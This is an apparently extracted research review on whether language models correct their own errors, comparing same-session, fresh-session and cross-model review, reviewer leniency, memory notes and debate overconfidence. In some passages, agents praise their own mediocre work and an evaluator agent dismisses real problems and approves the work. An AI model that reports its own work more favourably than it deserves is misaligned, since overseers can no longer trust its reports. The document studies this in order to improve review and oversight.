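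Reasoning models often write "Wait" unprompted, but they usually keep the answer they already had. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to find each possible answer stated in the reasoning, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

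A model that is usually right should confirm most of its first answers, so a high rate of confirmation doesn't by itself show that seeing an answer inflates the model's confidence in it. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B as soon as a small detector found a possible answer. Its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it finished its reasoning. About four in five first answers were therefore correct to confirm, and the extra reasoning reduced the number of errors by about a fifth. To find evidence of inflated confidence, a test would have to look only at the wrong first answers and identify which of them the model could have fixed.

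Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out repairs that a model makes before its first answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a test of such repairs. The researchers took reasoning that had led to a right answer, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model corrected the error in 26.9% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45.3%. In the remaining 27.8%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. Repairs are probably much more likely in this test than after a finished answer, because the model could solve these problems and still had work to do when it met the error.

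### When a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that self-correction helped newer models, especially on problems whose answers are easy to check. The clearest case was finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard, although checking a proposed set is simple. The table compares these puzzles with two multiple-choice tests, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (many kinds of reasoning) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each cell gives the percentage of all questions on which the model fixed a wrong answer and the percentage on which it broke a right one.

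| Model | Logic puzzles | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On the logic puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed almost no right ones to wrong, but the two numbers were much closer on the expert exam. Mistral Large first got 9.5% of the exam questions right, then abandoned almost two-thirds of those correct answers, which looks more like guessing again than checking. Seeing the earlier answer is an advantage on the logic puzzles because the model can test it against the formula line by line. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh second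 attempt, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

Models can also revise their answers too readily. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that a stronger model corrected a smaller share of its own errors than two weaker ones did, and calls this an "accuracy-correction paradox". On 500 of the harder grade-school maths problems, a DeepSeek chat model made 30 errors and corrected five of them (16.7%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29.1%). Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips.

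The suggestion is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to support it. The 95% interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35% and contains the other two models' rates. Each model also classified its own errors as deep or shallow, and the models were compared on different problems. The few problems that a strong model gets wrong are likely to be the hardest in the set. A fairer test would use problems that all three models got wrong.

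Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, provide a counterexample with much newer models. Thirteen models used a simulator's results to choose between four designs for a system that runs language models. The researchers had altered one calculation in the simulator, and its recommended design was still the best one in only half of the problems. Each model made 174 choices. After choosing, it had to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered.

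| Model | Right at first | Fixed | Broke | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the thirteen models and also fixed the largest share of its errors (two-thirds), so Li's paradox does not always hold.

The review made GPT-5.6 Terra reject the simulator's recommendations more often, but not much better at telling which ones were wrong. All 17 of its fixes were on problems where the recommendation was wrong, and all 15 of its breaks were on problems where it was right. So the changes weren't random, although the totals alone make them look that way.

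GPT-5.6 Sol's gain probably owes a lot to new information. The models could open files in both turns, but GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the altered code in only 4% of its first turns. By the end of the review, it had done so in 80% of conversations. Many of its early mistakes may therefore have come from not looking at the code until the review prompted it to. Hwang and colleagues point out that they did not test a fresh attempt with the same amount of extra computation, so the experiment can't show that reviewing an answer is better than starting again.

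### Training models to correct themselves

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In four common instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that can mark a correction. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the median trace contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. People who write or choose model replies for training prefer polished answers, so the training examples rarely include an error followed by its correction.

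To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy after an internal error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the traces were not about maths, which suggests that the model learned to check its work rather than learning new maths. The reduction slightly overstates the improvement, because accuracy after an external error fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the blind spot.

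Kang and colleagues used the same base model and seem to contradict this result. They built five training sets from the same set of about 6,000 maths problems and varied the share of examples in which reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one, from none to all. Changing the share made no consistent difference. After a wrong answer, the chance that the model's next answer was right stayed between 5% and 6%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right final answers, didn't improve correction much either. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of the first answer by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection by 0.1 points.

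The two studies probably measured different things. All of Kang and colleagues' training examples contained reflection, so every version of the model could learn the habit of checking its work. The model still lacked the ability to solve harder problems. Tsui started with a model that hardly ever checked its work and gave it planted errors, many of which it could already fix.

Developers can also train a model to report doubt about an answer, even if the model can't correct it. A model trained with Finlay and colleagues' method got the flu problem wrong but reported low confidence in its answer.

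### Why a mistake survives

That case shows why an uncorrected error is poor evidence of inflated confidence. A model may leave a mistake in place because it is too sure of the answer, because it doesn't know enough to notice or fix the mistake, or because its training included few examples of going back to correct one. Asking the model doesn't establish which reason applies. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found in six frontier models that a model's explanation of an error can disagree with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

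Tsui's external condition, which puts the error in a user's message, is the best test of whether a model knows enough to correct it. By that test, the models knew enough to correct most of the planted errors and at least 4% to 11% of the natural ones. Tsui measured only whether the final answer was right, so the results can't separate inflated confidence from habit. That would require measuring the model's confidence in each planted error before the word "Wait" appears. If confidence is high and falls when the error moves to the user's message, inflation is a good explanation. If confidence is already low and the model still ends its turn, the problem is habit.

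Li's results show that a model can correct more of its mistakes than it recognises. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but it fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them, presumably by solving some of the problems again. The prompt for the first task didn't say who had written the solution, so the model can't have accepted so many errors because it was told they were its own. Li tested only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong.

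Researchers can rule out confidence as an explanation for an uncorrected mistake by telling the model that its answer has failed. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write original trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. Three of the eight also judged all the questions, including their own. Each model then had to explain why its rejected questions had failed, and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but retrying each failed question with the same 23% chance of success would have given about 41%. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% repeated the earlier fault, most often after the model had written itself advice on how to avoid it.

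## Trials of review in the same session, in a fresh session and by another model

Developers can also try to catch more mistakes by changing the reviewer, which can be the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new session, or a different model. Many AI coding products already review their own work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 208,145 proposed code changes that one AI product had both written and reviewed, and 45,269 that a different AI product had reviewed. Of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code, three left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own changes than on other products'. That doesn't look like leniency toward their own work, but a small number of heavily reviewed changes account for most of the difference, and the two sets of changes may have differed.

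### Removing the conversation

If the conversation that produced a piece of work makes a model too sure of it, the same model should find more mistakes in a new session. Tsui's blind spot suggests the same. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, all in Korean: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all, and then reviewed the work in four ways. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

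| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

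Song first reported that review in a fresh session outperformed all three alternatives, then corrected this. The original tests had used only the first of three runs, and Song excluded one same-session run because its records could not be verified. In the corrected analysis, review in a fresh session significantly outperformed only the second same-session review (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

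Even the surviving result depends heavily on the first run, in which the fresh-session review scored 18.5 points higher than the second same-session review. It scored 2.5 points higher in the next run and 0.2 points lower in the last. The fresh-session reviewers also wrote in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean, while the scoring program looked for Korean keywords.

Song suggests that a second look in the same session adds noise. But the second reviews reported about as many problems as the first (5.5 per piece against 5.6), and fewer of those problems matched planted errors. That could happen if the model left out problems it had already reported. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next.

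The design may also miss the bias it was meant to detect. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so same-session reviewers were not rereading mistakes made in their own conversation. A real mistake often comes with the reasoning that led to it, which could make the mistake more convincing.

A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), compared which errors the reviews found. The overlap between two reviews is the number of errors both found divided by the number found by either. Overlap averaged 52% between two fresh-session reviews and 60% between a fresh-session review and a same-session review. Removing the conversation therefore made no visible difference to which errors the model noticed.

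### Self-review that rejects right answers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) found that a model approved too little of its own work, the opposite of what simple leniency predicts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. A reviewer, either Gemini itself or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, saw each problem and solution, then accepted the solution or rejected it with a written criticism. After a rejection, Gemini saw its solution and the criticism and had one chance to revise.

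| Result | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer kept after rejection | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer made wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Right answer kept after rejection | 15 | 1 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

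Self-review caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the right answers, while gpt-oss rejected 2%. Self-review scored 6 points higher than no review, which was not a significant gain (p = 0.146). Review by gpt-oss scored 12 points higher than no review, which was significant (p = 0.0005). The two final scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.238). A third reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems itself and changed no final answers.

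Tanveer reports that 15% of Gemini's rejections in self-review led to a repair (9 of 59), compared with 43% of gpt-oss's rejections (12 of 28). Part of this gap comes from the 18 right answers that Gemini rejected, since a right answer can't be repaired. Among rejected wrong answers, the rates are 22% (9 of 41) and 44% (12 of 27). Gemini also rejected 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss did, and those may have been harder to fix.

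This is good evidence against the idea that models always go easy on their own reasoning. It is weaker evidence about ownership bias, because the reviewer received only the problem and the solution, as in a fresh session. Tanveer also cut long solutions to their last 2,000 characters, with a note that earlier steps were missing, which could lead a strict reviewer to reject sound work. 16% of the gpt-oss reviews hit a usage limit and counted as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this lowers the number of errors gpt-oss caught, but it could also have hidden some false rejections.

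### When the first model keeps its answer

Self-review did little damage because in 15 of the 18 cases where Gemini wrongly rejected a correct answer, it then gave the same answer again. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. If it had replaced all 18 correct answers with wrong ones, its final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without review.

Tanveer calls this revision inertia, but of the answers that self-review rejected, Gemini kept 83% of the right ones and only 22% of the wrong ones. If seeing its earlier answer had simply made Gemini too confident, it should have kept more of the wrong ones too. A more likely explanation is that when Gemini reworks a problem, it tends to return to a right answer more reliably than to the same wrong one. Tanveer did not test Gemini's revisions without showing it its first answer, so it is unclear how much seeing that answer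 contributed.

A model can also fail to act on good criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition maths problems. In one, a reviewer sent criticism to a separate solver. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. In the first setup, 86% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error, against 64% of warnings in the discussion. But the reviewer's correct warnings changed the next answer only 34% of the time, against 94% in the discussion, and final accuracy was lower with the separate reviewer (85.2% against 89.2%).

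All the copies were the same model, so the difference must come from how they interacted. Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the solver's working context narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

Even when a model acts on a warning, its new answer is often wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that once a model flags an error on a nontrivial problem, its replacement answer is wrong more than half the time. In Tanveer's trial, Gemini changed 32 wrong answers after self-review, and 23 of the new answers were also wrong.

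### Strictness and judgement

A reviewer that rejects many right answers may be bad at telling right from wrong, or it may just reject on slight suspicion. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each solution gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, and that the levels for right and wrong solutions form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

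sensitivity d′ = z(share of wrong solutions rejected) − z(share of right solutions rejected)

criterion c = −½ × [z(share of wrong solutions rejected) + z(share of right solutions rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a higher c means a more lenient threshold.

The formulas applied to Tanveer's figures give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of −0.3 for Gemini reviewing its own work, and a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 1.0 for gpt-oss, the outside reviewer. The outside reviewer was therefore more lenient and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d′ is a rough estimate because it depends on a single false rejection.

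In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) studied how an earlier review affects a model's next one. Three open-weight models checked maths solutions that people had verified as correct, so any error the models reported was a false alarm. In some trials, the conversation already included the model's review and repair of a solution to an unrelated problem. In others, it included an exchange of about the same length on a different kind of task. The request to check the new solution was the same in all trials.

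The review-and-repair exchange lowered false alarms by 4.0 points for Qwen3.6 27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6 35B and 8.8 for Ministral 3 14B. Each model was tested with five wordings of the request, and false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations.

The models also checked solutions with known errors, so d′ and c can be calculated. With no earlier exchange, Ministral flagged 96.9% of the wrong solutions and 69.1% of the right ones. After a review-and-repair exchange, it flagged 95.7% and 62.6%. Its d′ barely changed, from about 1.37 to 1.40, while c rose from −1.18 to −1.02. c changed significantly in 13 of the 15 combinations and d′ in none. However, a change in d′ had to be twice as large as a change in c to reach significance, so the tests could have missed a small improvement in judgement.

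The extra leniency helped here because these models raised too many false alarms to begin with. The researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 to be wrong and most of the rest defensible but strict. A model that already missed many errors would probably get worse if it became more lenient.

This leniency applied to solutions that the models had not written, so it is not inflated confidence in their own answers. It also depended little on who had done the earlier review. On the two Qwen models, crediting the earlier exchange to another model, or moving it from the assistant turn to the user turn, changed the false-alarm rate by less than a point. A same-session reviewer may be more lenient than a fresh one because of the earlier work in the session, even if it does not favor its own answer.

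The effect isn't universal. The researchers excluded two Gemma models because even instructions to be strict or lenient hardly changed their false-alarm rates. In one, Gemma 4 31B, the review-and-repair exchange raised false alarms by 1.6 points. Other kinds of context can also make reviewers stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), showing AI overseers more of the record of how the work was done raised their rejection rate for correct work by 21 points, with almost no change in d′.

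### A reviewer from another family

Tanveer's outside reviewer came from a different model family, but it may also have been better at maths. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reviewer's ability matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's without running them. "Fixed" counts programs that failed before review and passed after it, and "broke" counts those that passed before and failed after.

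| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Fixed | Broke | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.12 |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.25 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.16 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.16 |

Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failing programs, so it did not usually stick to its wrong answers. Review by a model from a different family did not always help, since Codex broke far more of Claude's programs than it fixed. Even after Claude reviewed them, Codex's programs passed slightly less often than Claude's unreviewed programs. In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read, harmful reviews tended to replace a working program with a new design, while helpful ones repaired a small fault.

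Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more pairs. They measured what they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain from review is the percentage of accepted answers that are right minus the percentage of all answers that are right. If a model gets 60% of problems right, and 75% of the answers a reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Among 21 models with instruction or reasoning training, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the reviewer came from another model family. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they reviewed. As in Ansari and colleagues' medical study, shared habits could explain these results even if models don't favor answers because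 they wrote them.

Measured by verifier gain, though, self-review was the better choice in Tanveer's trial. Of the 41 answers that Gemini accepted from itself, 34 were right, a gain of 31 points. Of the 72 that gpt-oss accepted from Gemini, 51 were right, a gain of 19 points. Verifier gain is based on the assumption that the first model can keep producing new answers until the reviewer accepts one, so false rejections only take up time. In Tanveer's trial, each rejection led to a single revision, which could ruin a right answer. A strict reviewer is more useful when another attempt is easy to make.

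A second model may also help, either by finding different errors or by being a better reviewer. In Song's follow-up, one fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7% (p = 0.006). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair (76 of 145, against 82), so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had no advantage over Claude reviewing its own work.

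### Anthropic's builder and evaluator

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described agents that confidently praised their own work even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem was worst in web design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good. To address this, the engineer had one agent build an application and another evaluate it by clicking through it as a user would.

Separating the two roles did not remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read the evaluator's logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until its judgements seemed reasonable. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

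This is a practitioner's observation with no controlled comparison. The engineer asked both a single agent and the full system to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the full system's was playable. But the full system also had a planning agent, a much longer specification and more than 20 times the budget, so the comparison can't show how much the separate evaluator contributed. Like the bug-hunting prompt in Kaddour and colleagues' study, instructions to be sceptical may also lower scores for good and bad work alike.

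### Costs and outside checks

A fresh session uses the fewest tokens of these changes. Song estimates that the reviewer reads about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more if the whole conversation stays in context. In Tanveer's trial, each additional right answer took about 25,600 extra tokens with self-review and 23,700 with review by gpt-oss. Larger arrangements use far more. Yang and colleagues' single agent, which could retry after a failed submission, averaged 48,000 tokens per problem and got 78.8% right. The separate reviewer gained 6.4 points but used 400,000 tokens, and the group discussion gained 10.4 points but used 616,000.

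A more capable builder may not need the extra review. After the engineer at Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the new model could do reliably alone. The evaluator still found missing features in harder projects, such as a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build.

Tests that don't rely on a model's opinion can help more than changing the reviewer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Every request began in a fresh conversation, yet the agents completed only 51% of the series. When models reviewed finished code without knowing who had written it, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

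The researchers then ran hidden tests after each request. If the code failed, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix it. This raised the completion rate to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model, but it also led to a rise of 3 to 9 points in the share of series where a test that had passed later broke. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their missed errors after the bare message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test.

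The agents had usually run their own tests before declaring the work done, but these barely reduced the number of missed errors. The hidden tests came from the projects' human developers. Where such tests exist, a failed one shows that the code needs more work, whichever model reviews it. Essays and page designs usually have no such test, so the choice of reviewer matters more.

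## Long conversations and agents that re-read their own output

In Cuadron and Gupta's test, every request began in a fresh conversation, but the agents still had to build on code they had written earlier. An agent on a long task can encounter its earlier output in several places, and starting a fresh conversation removes only the earlier messages.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex summarise or trim the chat history when it grows too long. Many agents also keep a plan file where they tick off finished steps, and memory tools such as mem0 and LangMem extract facts from a conversation and store them for later sessions. The full history includes any doubts the model expressed along with its answer, but a summary, plan or memory note may preserve only the answer.

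### A guess that returns as a fact

Suppose an agent has to work out what a company paid its suppliers last year, including tax. A spreadsheet lists amounts that add up to 100,000, but nothing in it shows whether they include the 20% sales tax. They do, but the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that they don't.

| Step | What the agent does | What happens to the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Writes "amounts probably exclude tax, not checked" | It starts with a confidence of 0.70 |
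| 4 | Adds 20% and gets 120,000 | The error carries forward |
| 6 | Summarises: "Amounts exclude tax. Total 120,000." | The doubt disappears |
| 7 | Writes "tax treatment settled" in the plan file | A second record now supports it |
| 9 | Reads both records and reports 120,000 | It returns as a fact |

At step 4, the agent only carries the error forward. It needs a figure to continue, so using the more likely reading is reasonable. The total will be wrong whether or not the agent's confidence changes.

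The agent's confidence could be inflated from step 6 onwards. If it reads the summary at step 9 and is now 95% sure that the amounts exclude tax, its confidence has risen although it has learned nothing new about the spreadsheet. But if 95% of the unhedged statements in its summaries are true, 95% confidence in this one is reasonable, and the mistake was dropping the word "probably" from the summary.

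The agent would make a different mistake if it treated the plan file as independent confirmation of the summary. Both come from the same guess, so the agent would be counting that guess twice.

The final report is the same in all these cases, so a wrong total at step 9 is not evidence of inflation.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how much the wording of such notes matters. Five models received a wrong total without the work behind it. When told "You concluded the answer is" followed by the total, the models repeated it in 50% to 100% of 16 cases. When told that an earlier note recorded the total and that nobody had verified it, they repeated it in 0% to 81%. The second wording both dropped the claim that the model had reached the answer itself and added a doubt, so either change could explain the difference.

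Kwon also tested mem0 and LangMem on conversations in which a user mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Alice later lost that access, in a session that was not passed to the memory tools. Both tools stored her promotion as a plain fact, and an agent that relied on the note wrongly approved 11 or 12 of 16 requests. When the correction was in the same conversation, the agent wrongly approved none. These scenarios were constructed and the notes recorded a user's remark, so they show how a note can become outdated rather than how a model treats its own answers.

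An agent's note can also keep it from finding evidence that the note is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a failed call to an outside service. The agent is then less likely to try the service again, so it may never learn that the service works.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's old replies can mislead it, one remedy is to leave them out. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models, from the small Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, answered each user message from the second round on, given either the full history or one of four reduced versions. GPT-5 judged which reply was better and which stayed closer to the topic.

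The table counts the models that did about as well with the reduced history as with the full one. The researchers treated a gap of up to 10 points between the confidence intervals as negligible.

| What the model saw besides the new message | Similar quality | Similar focus on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The previous exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
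| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries and the previous exchange often worked as well as the full history with about an eighth of the context, partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. Summaries also made the models' replies about 25% shorter, because models that saw their full earlier replies tended to repeat them.

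The replies in these histories came from whichever chatbot the user had talked to, not from the model under test. In another experiment, the models saw their own replies, and replacing those with placeholders often worked about as well as keeping them.

Seeing old replies sometimes made a model's new reply worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later for code that used t-SNE, a different method. The model wrote correct code when it couldn't see its earlier reply, but when it could, it copied a setting meant for UMAP and introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as annotator, found problems of this general kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier interpretation after the user had changed the request.

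The researchers then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 problems in the three most common categories disappeared. This is good evidence that the length of the history did not cause them, but it shows little else, because a model can't repeat an old error that is no longer there, and some of the problems would probably have disappeared in any second attempt.

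### Replacing replies one at a time

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the earlier replies were the model's own. Five models received each of 627 instructions once as a single message and once in pieces over several turns. The instructions were of six kinds, including coding, maths and database queries. All five models scored lower when the instructions came in pieces, by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

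To test whether the models' own replies contributed to the problem, the researchers replayed the recorded user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041).

This small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to outside functions and fell by 0.133 on coding. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model that clearly did worse overall, with scores falling by 0.149. Coding scores may have fallen because the removed replies contained useful drafts.

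On tasks with right and wrong answers, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%), so the success rate rose by 5.6 percentage points. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the same model can answer differently on a second run.

Two controls suggest that the content of the history matters. On 264 conversations, replacing earlier replies with a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the length of the original reply raised it by 0.068. On 40 conversations with Qwen3 14B, replacing the replies scored 0.358 higher than rerunning the final turn with the history unchanged. That gain is so large partly because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly.

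They also replaced one reply at a time, in 237 conversations where the model had done worse when given the instruction in pieces than when given it all at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. Some of these improvements could be luck, because each conversation had about six replies to replace. If every rerun had a 15% chance of improving the score by luck, at least one of six would do so 62% of the time.

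Replacing a reply improved the score in 31.5% of cases, lowered it in 10.8% and made no difference in the rest. The average gain was 0.148, but a failed answer to a right-or-wrong question can't get worse, so even random changes would raise the average. In the control with Qwen3 14B, replacing a reply produced a score 0.085 higher than rerunning the conversation from that point. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether replacing it would help.

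Replacing a reply with a placeholder removes both its content and any sign that the model wrote it, so the gains could come from deleting a bad assumption, regardless of who made it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that a model's own words can mislead it, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked questions such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 immediately and incorrectly answered no, then supported its answer with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Across three kinds of question, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false supporting claims as false in a new session, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

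The models probably had more knowledge than their explanations showed. However, the researchers checked only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that past errors can also make new ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers filled the earlier assistant turns with totals containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, even for very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect after an error-free history.

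Inflated confidence is an unlikely explanation because of how the turns were scored. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model with complete confidence in its last total would still have scored 100% if it added correctly. Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that the models were continuing the pattern of the earlier turns, so a history full of mistakes made another mistake likely.

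Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Their earlier reasoning was also missing from the context, which may have helped them work through each turn afresh. Keeping only the most recent turns helped models without reasoning, but this suits a task where only the latest total matters. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because they also made mistakes while checking.

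Reasoning doesn't prevent every kind of carried-over error. In Huang and colleagues' conversations, GPT-5.2 repeated old mistakes even in its reasoning mode. Those mistakes were often false facts or outdated assumptions, which a model can reuse without making a new error.

### Confidence over the rounds of a debate

Most of these studies measured accuracy, quality or decisions, not confidence. They show that a model's earlier output influences its later steps, but they don't show why. The model may be too confident in its earlier answer, lack better information or copy text already in its context.

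Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, did measure confidence. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated policy questions in pairs. Each model gave three speeches and privately stated its chance of winning after each one. Both sides wrote their speeches for a round at the same time, so a model gave its estimate before seeing the reply to its latest speech.

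| Debate | Confidence after first speech | After third speech | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against another model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Against a copy, told its chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |

A model that debates a copy of itself wins half the time on average, if both sides are equally represented. Its average confidence should therefore stay at 50%, whatever the speeches contain. One side can have good reason to become more confident, but then the other should become less so. The rise to 75.2% is clear evidence of unjustified confidence. Confidence still rose, though by less, when the models were told the correct odds.

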